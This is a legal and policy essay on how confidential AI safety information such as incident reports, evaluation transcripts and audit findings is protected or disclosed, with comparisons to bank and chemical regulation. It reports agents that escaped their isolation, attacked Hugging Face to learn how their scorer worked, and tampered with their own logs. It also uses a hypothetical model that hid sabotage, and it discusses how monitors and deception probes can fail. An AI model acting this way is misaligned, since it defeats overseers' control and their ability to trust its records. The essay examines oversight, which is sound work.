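California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports. The exemption covers every document of these kinds, so nobody has to show that release would cause competitive harm or even that the document is sensitive. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the state will also publish a yearly summary of incidents without names. Because there are only about a dozen large developers, readers may be able to guess some of the names.

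New York's RAISE Act operates alongside the state's general Freedom of Information Law, which governs any record that no special statute exempts. That law protects trade secrets, but it protects other commercial information only if release would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. This test is close to the federal rule before *Argus Leader*. A developer that wanted to keep an embarrassing incident secret would struggle to meet it if the information had no commercial value, and would need to rely on the RAISE Act's own terms or another exemption. In California, the developer would only need to show that the record belongs to an exempt category.

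### Other ways out of the agency

**Congress.** FOIA's exemptions do not apply to requests from congressional committees. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving the company's natural gas reserve data to a House subcommittee. The D.C. Circuit allowed the transfer, assuming that Congress would handle the data responsibly. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in legislative proceedings, so an AI developer would mostly have to rely on a committee's promises to keep its data confidential.

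Committees do publish agency records. Lau and colleagues reported that on 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. Their roundup also lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want the next Congress to investigate.

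Export-control law is a useful model because it gives the relevant committees access to confidential licensing information but bars them from disclosing it unless the full committee finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule. If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order against a model, four committees would receive the order and any technical assessment within three days. The bill provides for a classified annex but not for removing trade secrets.

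**Courts.** The Attorney General might use the transcripts as evidence in a suit for penalties. A protective order can keep them confidential while the lawyers prepare. Keeping them confidential at trial is harder, because the public has a presumptive right to see the evidence on which a court relies. A judge can seal the premise of the test but needs specific reasons, and is less likely to seal the 12 failures if the case is about them.

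**Other agencies and contractors.** When one federal agency properly shares information with another, the Paperwork Reduction Act makes the receiving officials subject to the same secrecy laws and penalties. That protects the information from publication but doesn't limit how the second agency uses it. Nothing in section 5(n) would stop the Attorney General from consulting a safety file in an antitrust investigation of the same developer. If the file goes to a contractor, the developer depends for protection on the contract or on a special statute such as the Clean Water Act amendment.

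State attorneys general may be the weakest point in the bill. They can opt in to its reporting system, but the text is unclear about which version of an assessment report they then receive. One clause sends them the redacted version, while another lets them receive the unredacted reports that the IVO submits to the Under Secretary. Section 5(r) exempts records only from the federal FOIA, and the Trade Secrets Act does not bind state employees. A rival could therefore request the report in the state with the broadest public-records law. Congress could prevent this by giving unredacted reports only to states that can legally keep them secret.

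Secrecy law does little to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing files. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, whose department would hold the FRONTIER Act files. A company would have a weak takings claim after a theft, as it would after a leak, and the government's liability for negligence has broad exceptions. The best protection is for the agency to keep less material, which is another reason to let officials read transcripts without copying them.

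### When an agency knows of a danger

This law works fairly well for developers, but under it an agency can learn of a hazard and feel unable to mention it. If a hospital group used the model from the sabotage test to maintain its software, the Under Secretary could probably warn customers not to let the model change code unsupervised, since that reveals nothing about how the test works. But customers would ask how often the model had failed and in what circumstances, and a cautious official who could go to prison for disclosing too much may prefer to say nothing.

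The FRONTIER Act provides only partial relief. The Secretary of Commerce must publish final emergency orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days. Both kinds of order require an imminent catastrophic risk. For lesser dangers, the Under Secretary reports to Congress and the president once a year, without naming developers or disclosing trade secrets or risk-prevention mechanisms.

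Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding an agency's mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and cleared it to fly again in 2020. A passengers' group, Flyers Rights, requested the technical documents so that independent experts could examine the decision, but the agency withheld much of what Boeing had submitted. The group pointed out that the FAA and Boeing had promised transparency, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in 2023. According to Baker Botts's summary of the decision, such broad promises are not an explicit statement that confidential information will become public. An AI office that declared a model safe could refuse outside researchers in the same way, and it would probably have far less experience than the FAA.

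Congress dealt with part of this problem in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals. EPA must disclose confidential information if it determines that this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice, but it can skip the notice if the harm is imminent and substantial. EPA can also share information with doctors and other health professionals who explain why they need it and agree to keep it confidential. The act generally does not keep health and safety studies of chemicals on the market confidential, except for details such as how the company makes the chemical.

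A similar clause in an AI statute would let the Under Secretary publish the failure rate and the conditions under which the model failed, and also the premise of the test if publishing less would not be enough. After *Monsanto*, takings law would be only a modest obstacle to disclosing information from files submitted once the clause was in force. Deciding what risk is unreasonable would be harder. Toxicologists can often estimate how much of a chemical harms people, but there is no agreed way to convert 12 failures in 400 artificial trials into a probability of disaster.

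In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), the law professor Christopher Morten argues that federal agencies have more power to disclose companies' secrets than they use. He contends that many of the statutes that created or empower these agencies authorize disclosure in the public interest, and that a disclosure authorized by statute does not violate the Trade Secrets Act. He thinks agencies have been too ready to accept companies' secrecy claims and too afraid of being sued.

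Morten favors controlled release over posting everything online. Under controlled release, an agency gives information to people who will use it for research or public oversight and restricts commercial use. For example, the Under Secretary might give the transcripts to a university laboratory that signs an agreement not to share them with developers. The laboratory could then check whether 12 was the right count, and the developer would keep most of its advantage over rivals.

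Whether existing law allows this depends on the agency. The argument that it does is strong for an agency with an express power to publish, such as the transportation safety board, and weak for one with an express ban. For a new AI office, the question would be open unless Congress settled it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't settle it, because section 5(r) removes the duty to release records on request but neither forbids nor clearly authorizes the Under Secretary to release them voluntarily.

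Companies usually reply that they will submit less if agencies publish more. The D.C. Circuit took that worry seriously in *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992) and gave extra protection to information that companies volunteer. The argument is persuasive for voluntary testing, because a developer can decline to take part, but less so when a statute compels submission and penalizes omissions. Even then, a developer could write vaguer reports or avoid running a test whose result it would not want published. A law could limit this by specifying which tests to run and which results to record, but no regulator can require a test that only the developer has thought of. This seems the best argument for releasing results more freely than methods.

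### A framework that nobody outside can read

Secrecy can also discourage companies from volunteering for review. On 3 August 2026 the Trump White House announced that it had finished the framework for voluntary model reviews that Executive Order 14409 had called for, but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials told a handful of companies at a meeting that they would not publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms.

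The June order did not require publication. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) interpreted the order as allowing officials to classify the process for deciding which models are covered, while Axios interpreted it as requiring them to. The public also doesn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to models.

The leaked details of the framework are incomplete. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state of the art". In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) added that the final version had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. OpenAI's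 agents caused such an incident in July when they breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Officials may have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published cyber test could show foreign governments what the NSA can detect. But that does not explain why a developer should not be able to read the definition of a covered model or the rules on confidentiality. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no answer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

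Officials did not let even the invited companies scan or photograph the document, so, Axios reported, the companies are essentially relying on memory. A developer that later has to prove it was assured of privacy will need a signed agreement.

A journalist could also request the framework itself. Exemption 4 would not cover the document, because officials wrote it, but might cover the companies' comments on the draft. The government could withhold any part it had properly classified. It would have more trouble withholding the rest as internal deliberation, since courts generally do not let agencies use the exemption for deliberations to hide rules they actually apply. The president's closest staff are not subject to FOIA, so the journalist would have to ask an agency that holds a copy, perhaps the NSA.

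## What outside experts may see, keep and publish

An outside expert usually reads a developer's transcripts under a contract with the developer. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover a private expert's notes, and the criminal penalties for federal officials who disclose confidential information don't apply to the expert. The contract therefore determines most of what the expert may repeat. Until a mandate takes effect, a developer can refuse access to anyone who rejects its terms.

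### Contracts, liability and work for rivals

The basic document is a nondisclosure agreement, which normally covers everything non-public that the expert learns, much more than trade-secret law protects. In the sabotage example, the count of 12 failures in 400 trials is probably not a trade secret, but an expert who published it without permission could still be liable for breach of contract. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent.

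An expert who reveals the premise of the test also faces a trade-secret claim. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people who learn a secret under a duty of confidence are liable if they disclose or use it without consent. A court can order them to stop and to pay for the developer's losses. If they acted wilfully and maliciously, it can also award the developer up to twice that sum in additional damages.

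The act has one useful exception, which shields individuals from liability under federal or state trade-secret law if they tell a government official or a lawyer about a secret, in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an expert who told the California attorney general that a developer had falsified a statutory report, but not one who told a newspaper. It also may not help if the model is dangerous but the developer has broken no law.

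Developers also worry about what experts will remember. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in autumn 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A court might well enforce such a clause against an evaluation firm, because California courts uphold restrictions between businesses if they are reasonable. A clause that stopped the firm's employees from later taking jobs with a rival would be harder to enforce, since California voids most such restrictions on individuals. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit work.

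Limiting each evaluator to one developer also harms safety. An evaluator who has seen two laboratories can tell when one has unusually weak monitoring, and there are too few qualified evaluators for each developer to have its own.

### Correcting errors, removing secrets and controlling conclusions

Almost every contract lets the developer read a report before publication, but contracts differ on what the developer may do next. In the draft, the expert might report that the model concealed its sabotage 12 times and recommend that the developer not release the model.

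The developer might point out that two of the 12 transcripts are copies of the same trial. An expert should want to hear this, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. The expert still decides whether the developer is right.

As with a statutory report, the developer has a better case for removing the premise of the test than for removing the number of failures. Without that number, readers would see a recommendation but not the evidence for it. Reuters quoted a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what matters for judging risk.

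A developer that can make an expert change "should not release" to "could improve its safeguards" controls the conclusion. A right to approve the whole text has the same effect even if the developer never uses it, because the expert knows the developer could block publication over a sentence it dislikes. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a nonprofit, disclosed such a term in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

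Delaying publication is a milder form of control. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible if a finding would help an attacker, but customers may not read about a model's faults until after it is on sale.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, tested these distinctions in practice after the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on a hacking benchmark with some impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

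Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher went to OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope.

The investigators were originally due to have two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they said the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts when they returned on 15 and 16 August.

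The investigators corrected at least one mistake on that third visit. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. It was part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organized much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. If the review had ended after two days as planned, the published account might have repeated this mistake.

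Even the fuller data were hard to use. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were all extremely long, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they called unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent under investigation had tampered with small passages of its own record to disguise the command it ran. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

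OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers can't verify that, but people who had seen the originals put their names to it.

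The company commented on more than what to redact, and METR acknowledged making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. A change of emphasis can alter what a reader concludes even if every fact stays the same.

METR depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that these considerations had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

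That admission is unusually frank. No clause in the contract would have prevented the problem, because the pressure came from OpenAI's freedom not to invite anyone next time. A law requiring an investigation after every serious incident would remove much of that pressure.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a laboratory) should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

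Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

In private talks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks. Both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, according to these people, but by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

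Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

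OpenAI's answer is a clear improvement on the approval right that METR disclosed in June. Anthropic's approval right over newcomers is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise. It may be a reasonable precaution against leaks by an inexperienced firm, but a right to redact would give the same protection. The approval right also puts the most pressure on firms that have no established reputation to protect them if they object.

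By then, Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation without explaining how to do it, so it gave neither side much to bargain with.

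### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Selected models, training data, reasoning traces, monitoring records and approved staff | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
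| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success) | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
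| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not further defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold or redact material because sharing it is technically infeasible or to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

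The clause on staff conversations could matter a good deal, because it protects OpenAI from rumours but also from accurate accounts of things that nobody wrote down. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

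Transluce published the most detailed terms. Its unpaid, six-week assessment begins in early December, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. A second assessment should follow in early 2027.

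Transluce has editorial control, but it may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. Those are the models most likely to be used to help with OpenAI's research, and the public cannot test them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

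Critics mostly compare the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, complained that the company had too much say over what the assessors would investigate. thezvi noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

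OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". thezvi wrote that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information with an outside safety collaborator. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

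OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. That is fair for a first attempt, but a limited review is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. One transcript could show that a model had tried to subvert its controls, whereas access to chosen models over chosen periods can't establish that no model ever did. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers similarly said the limits on Apollo's pilot could prevent a definitive finding.

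### How much access a sound audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, for three audit tasks and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries and answers it had, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could substitute queries for access, or the reverse.

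The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers used 1,650 small models they had built. Access to the models' inner layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes were reasonably large. The gap is calculated from the model's predictions, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to examine the inner layers.

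In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. On the researchers' scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 with access to the raw number behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the inner layer nearest the output and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

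The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the inner layers, probes scored 0.90 on average. With a view of one inner layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

This seems to favor a compromise in which a developer lets an auditor see one layer through a remote connection without handing over the weights. The auditor would get most of the benefit. But even ordinary remote access can leak information about a model, so the developer would still want limits on use.

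But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data sometimes lowered it. A safety auditor usually looks for deception that nobody has labelled in advance, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant number. The fairness and manipulation tasks also used tiny models with five inputs, and the lies in the main test came from models the researchers had instructed to deceive.

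The experiment measured only access to models. It did not cover incident logs, meeting notes or conversations with staff, but the Hugging Face investigators depended on records and on employees who could explain them. The authors think their method could extend to documents and logs. Their results support matching an auditor's access to the question under review. A statute could do this by requiring the auditor to explain why each kind of access is necessary.

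### Review rooms, observers and sealed computation

A developer that agrees to show an expert a file can still control how the expert reads it. Secure access methods lower the risk of a leak, but each makes some problems harder to find.

**A review room** is an office where the expert reads files on the developer's computer, usually without internet access or permission to copy. It works well for a few hundred pages of code but would have worked badly for the Hugging Face transcripts, which three people could not have read without powerful software. The expert may also be unable to compare the files with outside evidence or ask an absent colleague about a strange result. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement.

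In a supervised session, an employee of the developer watches the expert work. Reuters reported that this was one of the measures under discussion in October. The observer can prevent copying and explain obscure file names, but also learns which files the expert finds suspicious. Few engineers will criticize their employer in front of a colleague. A recording of the expert's screen, held by a neutral party and opened only if someone alleges a leak, would deter copying without letting the developer see what the expert is investigating.

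The expert may also have secrets, such as test questions. Showing them to the developer can spoil the test, just as publishing them can. Position papers on evaluation usually concentrate on the developer's security, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too.

**Privacy-preserving computation** is meant to protect both sides. One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. The developer loads the 400 sabotage transcripts, the expert loads a program that detects concealed sabotage, and the only output is the number 12. Other versions compute on encrypted data, which requires less trust in the chip's maker but is generally too slow for extensive work with the largest models.

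A sealed calculation measures only what its program was written to measure. An expert using one to count cases of concealed sabotage would miss an agent that had begun editing its own logs. The result also doesn't show whether the developer loaded every transcript. If the developer ran 600 trials and left out the worst 200, the enclave would accurately count failures in the other 400. A digital fingerprint of each transcript, stored with a third party when the test runs, would expose later changes and deletions, but not a test that the developer never recorded.

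Brundage and colleagues also mention AI systems that summarize material too sensitive to share. The summaries could save a lot of time, but an expert should not rely on the developer's own model to summarize evidence about whether that model deceives people.

All these methods make it harder for others to repeat the work. For example, if only one team may enter the room, a second team can't check its count. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends as much transparency as possible by default and, where feasible, enough detail for other evaluators to replicate a result.

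### How courts handle source code and training data

Courts in patent and trade-secret cases have long used protective orders to let a company's opponents read its secrets. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for highly sensitive material. Under it, the company puts its source code on a secured computer with no internet access in a locked room. The other side's expert can search the code there and request paper copies of limited portions needed for the case.

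The company learns the expert's name and recent clients in advance and may object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the company must show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert. The embedded assessors have no such protection, since OpenAI can simply reject a member of Transluce's team. In court, a judge can also punish any misuse of the material as contempt.

In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models (*The New York Times v. OpenAI*). OpenAI let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts search its training data on machines that it controlled. In November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of these machines, after their team had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original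 folder structure and file names. The plaintiffs did not claim that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the plaintiffs had requested. A safety reviewer who keeps all their work on the developer's computers could lose it in the same way.

In a later dispute over ChatGPT conversations, the plaintiffs wanted a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce the articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence. An auditor has a similar reason to ask for all 400 sabotage transcripts, since the auditor needs the 388 other trials to check how often the model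 behaved well and whether the developer counted the failures correctly.

A protective order gives an expert better access than most evaluators can negotiate, but almost no right to publish. Litigation is also slow, and the expert can ask only for material relevant to the claims in the case.

Compelled review may open files that a voluntary assessment does not. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches discovery, the state's experts could ask a judge for records that METR and Redwood agreed to leave out of scope, such as records of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could object that some of them are privileged, but it could not choose different experts in response.

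## Banks, nuclear plants and drug makers under standing inspection

The assessors that OpenAI chose in November will leave after a few weeks or months. Banks, nuclear plants and drug factories must admit government inspectors for as long as they operate. These inspectors have worked under secrecy rules for decades, mostly without leaking what they saw, but they have missed or tolerated serious dangers.

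### What bank examiners see

Federal law lets a bank examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Most banks get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small and healthy. Dedicated teams follow the largest banks all year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises many banks, says its supervision includes regular meetings with managers, analysis of internal risk reports and "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. Such comparisons would be just as useful to an AI regulator. It would judge a model that concealed its sabotage in 12 of 400 trials differently if rivals' models had done so 60 times in the same test.

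Most of what passes between a bank and its examiners is confidential supervisory information. This includes examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and the bank's own documents about supervisory matters, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026). FOIA has a separate exemption for examination reports, so nobody has to show that a passage is commercial and confidential, as Exemption 4 requires. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* also bars examiners from revealing borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans.

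The ban also applies to the bank, which can't tell depositors its rating, even a good one. A bank supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally has to apply in writing and show good cause before sharing such information with an outsider. Under the same rules, a frontier developer couldn't publish a regulator's criticism or respond to it publicly. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to publish redacted versions of their assessments.

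Bank regulators have proposed loosening the rule for business purposes. In June and August 2026, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed letting banks share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without case-by-case approval, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Recipients would sign confidentiality agreements, so the proposals would not give the public any more information.

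The agencies have also been tightening their own handling of data. Hackers had read OCC staff emails for more than a year before the agency discovered the breach in 2025. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the regulators said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive material, partly by reviewing it at the bank. The records at stake include network diagrams and the results of simulated break-ins, which are much like the monitoring details in a developer's safety file. The regulators also promised to tell banks of a material breach within 72 hours. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean quoted in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, said banks could not sue to enforce that promise. An AI statute could make the same promise enforceable.

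### Privileged papers in a supervisor's hands

The bank examination privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations in lawsuits. It belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. Judges created it so that examiners and bankers could speak frankly. It does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause. If AI regulators had a similar privilege, a hospital suing over a model's sabotage could still get the count of 12 failures, but it might not get the examiner's view that the developer's management was careless. A FOIA exemption would not give that view the same protection, because FOIA does not control what a court can order someone to produce.

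A different rule protects papers that were privileged before the supervisor saw them. K&L Gates notes that in most courts, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to the government loses the privilege against everyone else, and that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted this position in 2012. Banks have an exception under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets a bank that submits information to a banking agency during supervision keep any privilege it could claim against anyone but the agency. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that the exception saves banks from choosing between making mandatory disclosures and keeping their privilege.

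It is less clear whether a bank must hand over such papers. An article on JD Supra states that bank regulators can fully interview in-house lawyers and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. Section 1828(x) does not settle the question because it covers only what happens after a bank submits the material.

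Frontier developers have no such exception. Suppose a developer's lawyers wrote a memo on whether the company could legally release the model that failed the sabotage test. If the developer gave the memo to the Commerce Department, the hospital's lawyers could probably demand it too. Congress could copy section 1828(x) into an AI statute, which should name every office that will receive files. As Mondaq described, the original banking provision did not name the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in 2010, so the bureau had to argue that the protection covered submissions to it. Congress added the bureau's name in 2012.

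### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and it depended on large deposits that government insurance did not cover. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, and California closed the bank.

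The Federal Reserve published its own review within seven weeks of SVB's failure. According to its *Key Takeaways*, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They had rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong from 2017 through 2021, and were planning to lower its rating when it failed. SVB had also failed its own liquidity tests, and it changed some of its risk-management assumptions so that its measured risks were smaller. A frontier developer could likewise rewrite a sabotage test until its model passed, and an outsider who saw only the final score would not know that the test had changed.

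Examiners had access to the bank and documented many problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve's list includes six on liquidity and one on interest-rate risk, and many of the others concerned computer security and vendors. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors were assertive enough but focused on the wrong risks. The review gave a different explanation, that examiners waited for more evidence and for consensus. Both accounts seem partly right, because the examiners wrote up many minor problems and were slow to act on the large ones.

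The timing of closer supervision also hurt SVB. The bank moved to a more demanding programme when it crossed $100 billion in assets, and its new supervisors then needed months to learn about it. The old ratings made them slower to judge the bank harshly. AI laws have similar thresholds, and a developer that quickly grew large enough to need an IVO might release two models before the IVO understood the first. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. That would have helped with SVB, because most of the assumptions behind its ratings dated from when it was much smaller.

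It is harder to say what publishing the supervisors' ratings and findings would have changed. SVB's accounts already showed that its bonds had lost nearly as much value as its entire capital, and most depositors took no notice. The ratings would have falsely reassured people. The findings might have warned them, but might also have started the run earlier, and that risk is the usual argument for secret supervision. The argument is weak for AI because a bad safety report could drive away a developer's customers but would not make the model more dangerous unless it described a weakness that attackers could use.

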